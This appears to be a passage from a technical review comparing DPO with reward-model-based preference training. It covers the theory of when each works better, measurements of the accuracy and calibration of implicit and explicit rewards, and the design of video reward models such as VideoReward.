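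Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the constraint and is unrelated to the weight in PG-DPO. With a large enough $\gamma$, the optimum favours the winner in every training pair. The margin is larger for outputs with low probability under the reference model, and it becomes unmanageably large for long outputs. For a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5, the reciprocal of the answer's probability is about $10^{30}$, so the formula would need rescaling before it could be used to distinguish hard pairs from easy ones.

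In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which also compares chat responses, its length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger when the reference model was deliberately degraded by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used for this fine-tuning, CPO scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. With 40%, they scored 24.3% and 16.0%. A different judge model scored these runs, so the scores aren't comparable with the first results. DPO does seem to perform worse when it starts from a poor reference model.

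It is less clear whether CPO helps for the reason given in its paper. The paper also reports results for a simpler fix that replaces every negative $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero, which removes the fault identified in the theory. This fix scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so most of the difference must come from something else in CPO's margin.

CPO also does not address likelihood displacement. Its guarantee concerns the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, and model B, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, meets it just as well as model A.

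## Theory: when each route should do better

The proof that DPO and reward-based training share an optimum assumes that the networks can represent the right answer and that preference pairs are unlimited. Real projects often meet neither condition. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when each assumption fails.

The measure of a trained generator here is the objective that both routes start from, computed with the true scores. Reward-based training maximises this objective directly, so if its scores are correct, no other method can do better on this measure.

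### Unlimited data

In the table, a network is "too weak" if no setting of its parameters gives the right answer, however many pairs it trains on.

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator can represent the optimum** | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Generator too weak** | Reward-model route does at least as well | Either can win |

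Shi and colleagues prove that one route can be strictly better by constructing small examples with three possible outputs. The table therefore shows what can happen, but not how often it happens or how much it matters.

When the reward model and the generator are both expressive enough, the reward model recovers the true scores up to a constant, and training finds the best generator for those scores. The DPO loss is lowest at the same generator. Online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs from the current model with new preference labels, can follow roughly the same path as reward-based training, but only if it oversamples pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart. The approximation gets worse as the true scores spread out.

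**Only the generator is too weak.** Suppose the falling-glass prompt has three possible clips, in which the glass shatters, cracks in two, or sinks into the floor. The first two each have a true score of 12, and the third scores 0. Beta is 1, and the reference model makes each clip a third of the time. The generator has only one adjustable parameter, $t$, which multiplies the weight of the shattering clip and divides the weight of the cracking clip. The sinking clip's weight stays at 1.

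This generator cannot favour both good clips at once, so it does best by favouring one. At the largest $t$ allowed in the example, about 7.4, it shows shattering 87% of the time, cracking 2% and sinking 12%, and the objective rises from 8.0 to 9.9. A developer with the correct scores would find this solution.

DPO leaves $t$ at 1, so the glass still sinks a third of the time. Annotators pick shattering and cracking equally often when they compare the two, which favours $t=1$. Comparisons of shattering with sinking push $t$ up, and comparisons of cracking with sinking push it down equally. The DPO loss rewards accurate predictions of annotators' choices, so it penalises a generator that strongly favours shattering over cracking, even though that generator makes better videos.

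Fresh pairs do not help in this example. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO returns to $t=1$ from any starting point, even with the sampling scheme that best matches the reward objective.

**Only the reward model is too weak.** Here the generator is unrestricted, but the reward model must score the sinking clip as the average of the other two. Annotators like shattering and cracking equally, so the best fit gives all three clips the same score. Training against a constant score doesn't change the generator. DPO avoids this limit because it doesn't use a separate reward model. With true scores of 1, 1 and 0 and a beta of 0.5, it reaches the optimum, where the glass sinks 6% of the time.

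**Both are too weak.** If the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly the same scores, they learn the same ones and the two routes tie. Online DPO can then beat both routes. For the same generator with one control, but with true scores of 24 for shattering, 12 for cracking and 0 for sinking, offline DPO shows shattering about 59% of the time and online DPO 87%. The restricted generator cannot fit every comparison, and online sampling concentrates training on the clips it now makes. However, online DPO also receives new, correct labels for those clips, while the reward model in this comparison learns only from the original labels.

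If the two sets of possible scores differ, the result depends on which learned reward leads to the better generator, and that may not be the one that predicts choices better. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model wrongly puts cracking below sinking, while DPO's implicit reward is the same for all three clips and fits the preferences better. The faulty reward model still produces the better generator (0.73 against 0.67), because its mistake happens to make the generator concentrate on shattering.

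### Limited data

With few pairs, the question becomes how much each network has to learn. A reward model for text has to score only finished responses. A generator writes one token at a time, so it needs a value for every partial response, which depends on how the reference model would probably continue:

$$q^*(\text{partial response})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big]$$

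The average is over the reference model's possible completions. Suppose a two-word response scores 2 if the second word is "broke" and 0 otherwise, and beta is 1. The reference model writes "broke" half the time after "glass" but only 10% of the time after "cup". The values of the two opening words are then 1.43 and 0.49, so the optimal model makes "glass" 2.6 times as likely relative to "cup" as it was before. Because the score doesn't depend on the first word, a reward model only has to learn that "broke" is good, whereas DPO has to learn a different value for each opening word.

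Shi and colleagues turn this intuition into a result about sample size. Their task has two tokens, and $d$ numbers describe each token. The true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of those numbers, but the value that DPO has to learn can depend on all of them. With $n$ preference pairs, the squared error in the predicted score gaps is of the order

$$\text{reward model: }\frac{k\log d}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d}{n}$$

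If $d$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 50, then $k\log d$ is about 460. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is about 22 times as large, so it would need about 22 times as many pairs to match the reward model.

The advantage shrinks quickly if the reward is less simple. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. For $d=10{,}000$, $k$ is then between 420 and 750, and the ratio falls to between 2.6 and 1.4.

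The theorem also relies on restrictive assumptions: the second token in every training response repeats the first, and both methods start with the correct weights for the second token. The proof does not extend directly to three or more tokens. The reward model achieves the rate above only with an estimator that takes the number of relevant features as an input and searches for the best combination of that many features. This search is impractical when there are thousands of features. A more practical estimator, which penalises the total size of the weights, has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

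That slower rate matters because the proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ holds only for very large $n$, of order $d^2$ or more, which is at least 100 million pairs in the example. At that size, DPO's error is about 0.0001, while the practical estimator is only guaranteed an error below about 0.002. This guarantee is better than $d/n$ only below about 217,000 pairs, where the lower bound for DPO does not apply. The proven advantage therefore depends on the impractical estimator.

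DPO might also avoid the problem. The complicated part of its target comes from the reference model, which the developer already has. In the two-token task, a developer could compute that part exactly and use DPO to learn only a simple correction to it. The lemma that Shi and colleagues use for the reward model would then give DPO the same rate as the reward model. For a real language model, though, the computation would require averaging over every possible continuation.

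The difference disappears if a linear model of this kind chooses the whole response in one step. The reward model and the generator then have the same optimal parameters and need the same amount of data.

### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters, using prompts and preferences from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. An existing harmlessness scorer served as the true reward. They weakened the generator by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer. They used the true scorer as the strong reward model. They compared online DPO with reward-based training on 10,000 prompts, repeating each run with three random seeds.

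The results matched the theory. Reward-based training did better when only the generator was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. When both were weakened, reward-based training did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a particularly weak reward model. When neither was weakened, reward-based training outperformed online DPO as they scaled up the true scores, consistent with the prediction that online DPO's approximation would get worse.

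In all of these runs, online DPO learned from the true scorer's preferences, even when reward-based training had to use the weak reward model. DPO therefore won partly because it had a better scorer. A developer with access to that scorer could also have trained against its scores directly.

In a separate test of sample size, Shi and colleagues trained the same starting model either with DPO or as a reward model, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for overall quality or for safety. Every model correctly ranked at least 85% of its training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This supports the claim that a reward model needs less data, but it does not show that the simplicity of the reward is the cause.

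### Why a detour through a reward model can help

A reward model fitted to preference pairs cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new outputs from the generator adds no human judgements. Training in two stages may therefore lose information, yet it usually works better in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle.

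Their experiments isolate the effect unusually well. They trained Pythia language models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. For offline DPO, they used about 93,000 human preference pairs. For the two-stage runs, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint. They used it to score 25 summaries per prompt sampled from the generator, then ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both routes used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of training steps, so they differed only in the pairs used for DPO.

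With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of human-labelled pairs. Without any new human labels, a round of two-stage training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

They considered five other explanations:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model trained on the old pairs supplies all the new labels, so the samples carry no new information about preferences.
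- **Offline DPO controls drift poorly.** Both routes used the same penalty in these experiments, and earlier work found that adding an explicit drift penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap.
- **Extra samples make optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the two-stage route barely improved the results.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Two-stage training still improved the model that had finished offline DPO.
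- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs.** They did, but they also predicted preferences better on familiar ones. Swamy and colleagues therefore regard better generalisation as something that still needs an explanation.

A result on the narrower dataset also favours fresh samples. When the offline pairs came from the starting model, offline DPO roughly matched two-stage training from the same starting point. The reward model became useful in the next round, when it could label summaries from the improved model. Redundant samples may still help a network learn, even if they add no information in the formal sense.

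Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that a reward model helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If a simple rule can recognise a good summary, the reward model will probably learn something close to it. The second stage then only has to search generators that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline DPO searches all generators.

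Several findings fit this theory. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the generator, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also compared ways of scoring text with the same kind of network. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than one that summed token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worse still.

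They then tested two tasks where the advantage should vanish. The first was writing two-word summaries, which are much easier to generate. Two-stage training improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point. The second used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words follow a human-written reference, as the true reward. To judge summaries this way, a model would have to know the reference, and it could then simply copy it. Two-stage training brought no improvement, even though the model could still improve, as another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

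Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the offline pairs probably cover more of what the generator might write. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new prompt, so it may have scored summaries poorly. Under Shi and colleagues' analysis, a weak reward model would also remove the advantage. Razin and colleagues have since challenged one version of the generation-verification account with a task about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network exactly once.

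*Beyond RLHF* (2025) supports the case for a simple reward model with a different theory. It assumes that people's choices depend on how probable each response is under an ideal language model, and bounds the distance between the trained model and that ideal. Leaving out constants and the allowed probability of failure, the bounds are

$$\text{DPO-like: }\frac{C_\Pi\ln|\Pi|}{\gamma^2 n}\qquad\qquad\text{reward-based: }\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}+\frac{C_R\ln|R|}{\gamma^2 n}$$

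Here $|\Pi|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of possible generators and reward models, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly probabilities affect choices. $C_\Pi$ and $C_R$ measure how poorly the labelled responses cover those that the ideal model would write. Poor coverage multiplies the complexity of the generator, $\ln|\Pi|$, in the DPO-like bound, but only that of the reward model, $\ln|R|$, in the reward-based bound. If both coverage terms are 20, $\gamma$ is 1, $\ln|\Pi|$ is 1,000 and $\ln|R|$ is 100, the bounds are $20{,}000/n$ for the DPO-like method and $3{,}000/n$ for the reward-based one. These are upper limits on the error, so they do not prove that the DPO-like method does worse.

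In the paper's summarisation experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO beat human-written summaries in 47.3% of comparisons, while RLHF beat them in 72.0%. A method that trains the generator to reproduce a reward model's predicted preferences, without reinforcement learning, reached 73.8%. In the paper's theory, this method has the same bound as the DPO-like one unless its responses come from a better-aligned starting model, so the difference between the bounds may not explain the methods' different results in practice.

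### What carries over to images and video

All three papers tested only language models. Shi and colleagues' unlimited-data cases require only a set of outputs with scores and probabilities, so they could apply equally well to video clips. But they assume that DPO minimises its exact loss, while Diffusion-DPO minimises an approximate bound using noised copies of the clips. Diffusion-DPO may therefore miss the optimum even with a strong generator and unlimited pairs, which makes the prediction that DPO beats a weak reward model less certain for video.

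The tie between equally limited networks is also less relevant to image and video models. Developers of language models usually build both networks from the same kind of model, but image and video developers often use a separate vision-language model as the scorer, and its strengths and weaknesses will differ from the generator's. Each network may therefore be able to represent some ways of scoring outputs that the other can't, and Shi and colleagues don't analyse this case.

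Token values have a counterpart in diffusion. A half-denoised clip of the falling glass could still become many finished clips. At that point, the optimal generator has to take into account the scores of all of them, weighted by how likely the reference model is to produce each one. A diffusion model trained with DPO therefore also has to learn values that mix the reward with the reference model. The error rates do not carry over to diffusion, because they depend on two choices from a fixed vocabulary and on linear features.

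Judging video is plausibly easier than generating it. A viewer can see at once that a glass has sunk into the floor, while a generator has to get the motion, contact and fragments right in every frame. But two-stage training benefits only if the rule for judging is also easy for a reward model to learn from the available pairs. If Swamy and colleagues are right about why short outputs removed the advantage, a reward model should help one-step image generators less than fifty-step ones. None of the three papers tested this.

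## Measurements: how accurate and calibrated the two kinds of reward are

If a reward model learns a simple rule for judging outputs, it should judge new outputs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. Researchers can test this without training a generator any further. They use both kinds of reward to score pairs of outputs that were not in the training data, and count how often the preferred output gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

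Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version of this test in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds of reward from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit reward model turns the network's hidden state for the whole answer into one number, while the implicit reward depends on the probability of each token.

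In the first experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed, which served as winners, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked all of these answers correctly. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit reward models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. The implicit rewards almost always scored the reworded disagreement higher, whereas a mere failure to recognise the new wording would have produced results close to guessing.

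The next experiments used ordinary preference data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The margin in the table is the absolute difference between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
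| Chat | Chat answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit rewards when only the wording changed, but not when the task changed. After training on chat, the implicit rewards were 10 points more accurate on maths and code. After training on maths, both kinds were close to chance on chat and code.

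Razin and colleagues count the wider margins of explicit rewards as a further benefit, because reinforcement learning progresses slowly when scores barely vary. But a margin can be wide even when the worse answer scores higher. On maths and code, the explicit models trained on chat had wider margins than the implicit rewards but lower accuracy.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a difference on unfamiliar data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, they trained both kinds of reward on one preference dataset and tested them on five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model did better in 52% of comparisons, effectively a tie. On the other datasets, it did better in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

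The two studies changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one for maths and code. Lin and colleagues moved between datasets of chat, instructions, question answering and summaries, where good answers have much the same qualities. Moving from chat to mathematics changes what makes an answer good. The advantage of explicit rewards probably depends on the task staying roughly the same.

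### Why rewording defeats the implicit reward

To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer. They assumed that training adjusts only the network's last layer and leaves its hidden states fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

$$h\cdot(h_w-h_l)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state of the other answer, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are those of the winner and loser. The other answer's score rises if its hidden state is more like the winner's than the loser's. Language models tend to give sentences with similar meanings similar hidden states, so a reworded winner gains along with the original.

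For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the other answer and one from the training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token $a$ in the other answer and a token $b$ in the winner, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a\mid c_b)-\pi(b\mid c_a)+\sum_v \pi(v\mid c_a)\,\pi(v\mid c_b)$$

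where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the texts that precede the two tokens, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in both places the model expects either "agree" or "concur", with a probability of 50% each. If the winner contains "agree", the coefficient for another answer with "agree" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For an answer with "concur", it is −0.5. The two words compete for the same probability, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. The signs reverse for the loser, whose synonyms can gain. This is how an implicit reward can end up ranking reworded answers backwards.

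The effect is easiest to see in single-token answers. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" changes the output vectors of only those two words. The gap in implicit reward between "Sure" and "Nope" stays at zero, so the implicit reward does no better than chance at ranking them. Razin and colleagues prove this for fixed hidden states, and the weakness remained in their experiments, which trained the whole network. They also tested whether the difference came from the implicit reward's use of a reference model or its dependence on the hidden states of unfinished answers, and neither explained it.

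In video, the closest thing to a reworded answer is a clip of the same event with different lighting or a different camera angle. It isn't clear whether Diffusion-DPO has the same weakness with such clips, because a diffusion model's implicit reward comes from denoising errors and there is no vocabulary in which raising one word's probability lowers another's.

### Recognising answers that the model cannot write

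Another explanation for the difference is that an implicit reward is harder to train, since the same network has to generate good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt described a set of points and the links between them. The preferred answer was a route that visited every point once and returned to the start, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that did not form such a route. These routes are easy to check but believed to be very hard to find in general.

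The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly on new networks, and the explicit reward model ranked 98.0% correctly. But the language model whose probabilities define the implicit reward produced no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures change from the reference model. If beta is 0.1 and correct routes need a reward lead of 1 over incorrect ones, their probability has to grow by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct route once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the trained model will still almost never find one.

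The result weakens part of the evidence for Swamy and colleagues' theory that a reward model helps because judging is easier than writing. The lower accuracy of implicit rewards had seemed to support that theory. But the Hamiltonian experiment shows that a network can learn to judge without learning to write, so the difficulty of writing need not make an implicit reward less accurate. Razin and colleagues accept that the theory may still explain why generators trained with DPO are often worse than those trained against a reward model.

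### How to check calibration

Ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gap between scores. A scorer that gives the better clip a 51% chance of winning gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. To check calibration, researchers group pairs by the predicted chance and compare it with what annotators chose. Suppose a video scorer makes predictions for 100 pairs of falling-glass clips:

| Predicted chance that clip A wins | Number of pairs | Annotators chose clip A | Difference |
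|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 58% | 2 points |
| 90% | 50 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. Here it is 0.11, and nearly all of it comes from overconfidence in the second group. Halving every score would lower the predictions to 55% and 75% and the error to 0.04, without changing the ranking of any pair. This correction, called temperature scaling, works just as well on DPO's implicit reward.

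Preference datasets list the winner first, which makes it easy to get the check wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that if the check keeps this order, the first output wins 100% of the time in every group. A scorer could then reach zero error only by being certain about every pair. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids the problem by including each pair in both orders.

A low ECE can also be uninformative. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a predictor that always returns the average gets a perfect ECE. With both orders included, a scorer that gives every clip a 50% chance would do so. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, can reveal this problem. Lower scores are better, and this scorer gets 0.25, while the corrected scorer in the example gets 0.23.

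Explicit reward models for text can be well calibrated after their scores are corrected. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on conversations with real users, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76%. Its developers fitted a scale and an offset to half of the test pairs and measured the error on the other half, so the figure describes corrected scores on data similar to that used to fit the correction.

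The nearest visual measurement comes from robotics, where *Rewarding DINO* (2026) predicts from camera images how well a robot is doing at a task and compares its predictions with known rewards. The ECE was 0.043 after temperature scaling and 0.001 after isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve. This shows that scores computed from images can be well calibrated, at least when there is a correct answer to fit them to, which there isn't for human taste in generated video.

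### Comparing implicit and explicit probabilities

With one label per pair, nobody knows how often annotators would choose each output. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, avoided this problem by replacing the annotators with a large reward model, whose scores gave a "true" probability for every pair. They used it to label pairs of chat answers, then trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on the labels, starting both from the same Pythia checkpoint.

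On new pairs, the distribution of the explicit model's probabilities was closer to the true distribution than the implicit reward's was. The explicit model was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 answers. But the evidence on probabilities is a plot of distributions, without a measurement of calibration error, and two models can have the same distribution while disagreeing about which pairs are close.

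The comparison also favours the explicit model. The stand-in for the annotators was an explicit reward model, so the explicit model had the right form to copy it. According to the main text, all the experiments used the same learning rate, but the appendix lists a rate for the explicit model ten times as high as the DPO model's. The implicit probability also appears both with and without beta. Beta was 0.05, so leaving it out would multiply every reward gap by 20 and turn a 60% prediction into near certainty. If the plot left beta out, the implicit reward would look much worse calibrated than it is.

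A separate test by Zhang and colleagues used matching learning rates and gives stronger evidence. They assigned the training labels at random, so there was no pattern to learn. The DPO model memorised the labels almost perfectly over three passes through the data, and its predictions on correctly labelled pairs got worse. The explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing on both the random and the correct labels. Training on noisy labels can therefore make an implicit reward highly confident about preferences that were assigned by chance.

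### What better probabilities do for training

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an explicit reward model improves the generator. They compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, in which the generator writes new answers and DPO trains it on the ones a reward scores highest and lowest. Each win rate below is the average of two, one against the starting model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the dataset. The stand-in for the annotators judged both comparisons.

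| Training | Source of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original labels | 63.26% |
| Offline, with probabilities | Original labels and explicit model | 67.95% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Implicit reward | 66.76% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Explicit model | 72.69% |
| Iterative, with probabilities | Explicit model | 74.25% |

Generating new answers and labelling them with the implicit reward gained 3.5 points over offline DPO. Labelling them with the explicit reward model instead gained another 5.9 points. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern with a 2-billion-parameter model. Its win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after offline DPO, and two more rounds raised it to 11.1% with implicit labels or 13.9% with explicit labels.

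The rows "with probabilities" use a method that Zhang and colleagues call DP3O. It trains on the explicit model's probability that the winner wins, alone or mixed with the original label, whereas ordinary DPO treats the winner as certain to win. If the explicit model's probability is 70% and is used alone, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0.85, which corresponds to the same 70%.

Keeping the probabilities matters most when the labels are poor. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, offline DPO won 49.1% of comparisons, ordinary iterative DPO 54.4% and offline DP3O 59.6%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and DP3O to 39.9%, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3%. The explicit model had by then learned very little, yet iterative DPO still turned the model's slight preferences into definite winners and losers and trained on them in every round.

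An explicit model can also be badly calibrated when it ranks well. In another test, a language model acting as a judge supplied the true preferences, so they no longer followed the Bradley-Terry model. The explicit model ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly, but its ECE was 0.24. It was still better calibrated than two smaller language models used as judges, whose ECEs were 0.46 and 0.32. The test did not include DPO's implicit reward.

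### How VideoReward learned to score video

For video, the design of the scorer matters as much as the choice between explicit and implicit rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, tested several designs while building VideoReward, which is often called VideoAlign after the project. Xu and colleagues used it under that second name to select their training pairs.

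Liu and colleagues collected 16,000 prompts and made 108,000 videos with 12 video models. From these they built 182,000 triplets, each with a prompt and two videos from different models. Annotators chose the better video, or declared a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. They also rated each video from 1 to 5. Because the same people gave both kinds of label, the team could compare training on choices with training on ratings.

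The table gives the scorers' accuracy on a separate benchmark of 26,500 pairs. "Clear" means the test leaves out pairs that annotators called a tie.

| Training of the scorer | Visual quality, clear | Visual quality, with ties | Motion, clear | Motion, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 73.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 61.2% |
| Choices, Bradley-Terry | 77.1% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 59.4% |
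| Choices and ties | 76.3% | 60.5% | 72.4% | 64.6% |
| Choices and ties, separate tokens | 75.7% | 59.7% | 74.7% | 66.0% |

Training on choices between two videos worked better than training on ratings for predicting which video people prefer. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often see a small difference between two videos that both deserve a 4. The measure also suits choices, since it only tests predictions of which video is better, not whether a rating-based score of 4 corresponds to a good video.

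The ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer did poorly once the test included ties. Its accuracy on motion was 59.4%, compared with 59.1% for random scores. Ties are so common for motion that calling every pair a tie does as well as random scores. The scorer was trained only on pairs with a clear winner, so it often gave tied videos very different scores.

Liu and colleagues fixed this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes ties. In its standard form, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two scores, the chance that A wins is

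$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}$$

and the chance of a tie is whatever remains after adding the chances of a win for A and for B. They set $\theta$ to 5. Two videos with equal scores then have a 67% chance of a tie, and each has a 17% chance of winning. If A leads by 2, it wins 60% of the time and ties 38% of the time. Training on tied pairs now pulls their scores together, and in validation the gaps for ties clustered near zero.

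This improves calibration within a pair, but the probabilities may still be wrong. The developers chose $\theta$ by hand, so the model gives a tie a 67% probability when two scores are equal, regardless of how often annotators judge such pairs to be tied. The accuracy figures with ties also depend on a cut-off for how small a gap counts as a tie, and the reported figures use whichever cut-off gives the best result.

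### When the prompt changes the visual score

Another fault affected comparisons between prompts. Many scorers read the video and the prompt together and compute all their scores from the last token. Liu and colleagues found that these scorers could give the same video a different visual quality score when it was paired with a different prompt.

Their solution puts special tokens for scoring visual quality and motion quality after the video but before the prompt. Each token can draw only on what comes before it, so these two scores cannot depend on the prompt. A third token, for scoring how well the video matches the prompt, comes after the prompt. This raised accuracy on motion and slightly lowered it on visual quality (last row of the table).

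With this change, one video always gets the same visual score. Scores for different videos may still not be comparable, because the two videos in each training pair share a prompt. The scorer no longer receives the word "glass", but it can detect glass in the video and could still score every clip that shows it too high.

An explicit reward model can also become less accurate as generators improve. VideoScore, an older scorer, ranked 71.7% of pairs correctly on clips from early video models but 50.2% on clips from newer models, which is no better than guessing. VideoReward ranked 72.9% correctly on the older clips and 73.6% on the newer ones. Training against a reward model is meant to improve the generator, so the training itself could make the reward model less accurate.

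### Judging two videos together or one at a time

A scorer that rates each video alone seems more likely to have an absolute scale than one that compares two. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using general-purpose vision-language models as judges. The benchmark tests whether a video shows a plausible outcome, such as an apple falling from a branch when the prompt calls for it. Fifteen annotators rated 1,400 videos from 11 generators for reasoning, consistency over time and appearance, and the researchers turned the ratings into about 6,000 preference pairs.

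In pairwise judging, the model compares two videos and picks a winner or declares a tie. In single-video judging, it scores each video from 1 to 5, and the video with the higher score wins unless the scores are less than 0.1 apart, which counts as a tie. The correlation in the table is Spearman's, which compares the order of the model's scores with the order of the annotators' scores.

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy, with ties | Single-video accuracy | Single-video correlation |
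|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 53.4% | 0.565 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.4% | 55.8% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 67.1% | 57.8% | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 67.7% | 57.9% | 0.626 |

Pairwise judging was about 10 points more accurate than judging single videos for every judge except Gemini. Ties account for much of this gap. Without them, the larger Qwen model's accuracy was 73.1% in pairwise judging and 67.6% with single videos.

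Pairwise judges were less accurate when the two videos were close in quality. Accuracy was 89.1% when the annotators' scores for the two videos differed by more than 1.5 points, and 47.5% when they differed by 0.5 or less. As a generator improves, more pairs of its outputs for the same prompt may be this close in quality.

The way a judge samples a video can also distort its choices. The pairwise judge that Wu and colleagues used to rank the generators received eight frames of every video, regardless of length. It ranked the 8-second and 12-second versions of Sora 2 first and second, while annotators ranked them fifth and sixth. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer clips looked richer because the same number of frames covered more events. A different method, based on checking answers to factual questions about each video, produced a ranking much closer to the annotators' (a correlation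 of 0.955, against 0.804 for the pairwise judge).

Wu and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging is better for agreement and single-video scoring is better for calibration. Their evidence for the calibration claim is the correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. If annotators rate four videos 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, the correlation is 1. A developer who accepted every video the judge scored above 3.5 would still accept the worst one.

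### Which kinds of calibration have evidence

Other papers on image and video rewards use "calibrated" in still looser ways. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) presents a "calibrated" reward model for video, where the word refers to training with one loss on the error in each score and another on the overall distribution of scores. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, remark that training on pairs often gives "better calibrated training signals", but they offer this as background, not as a measurement.

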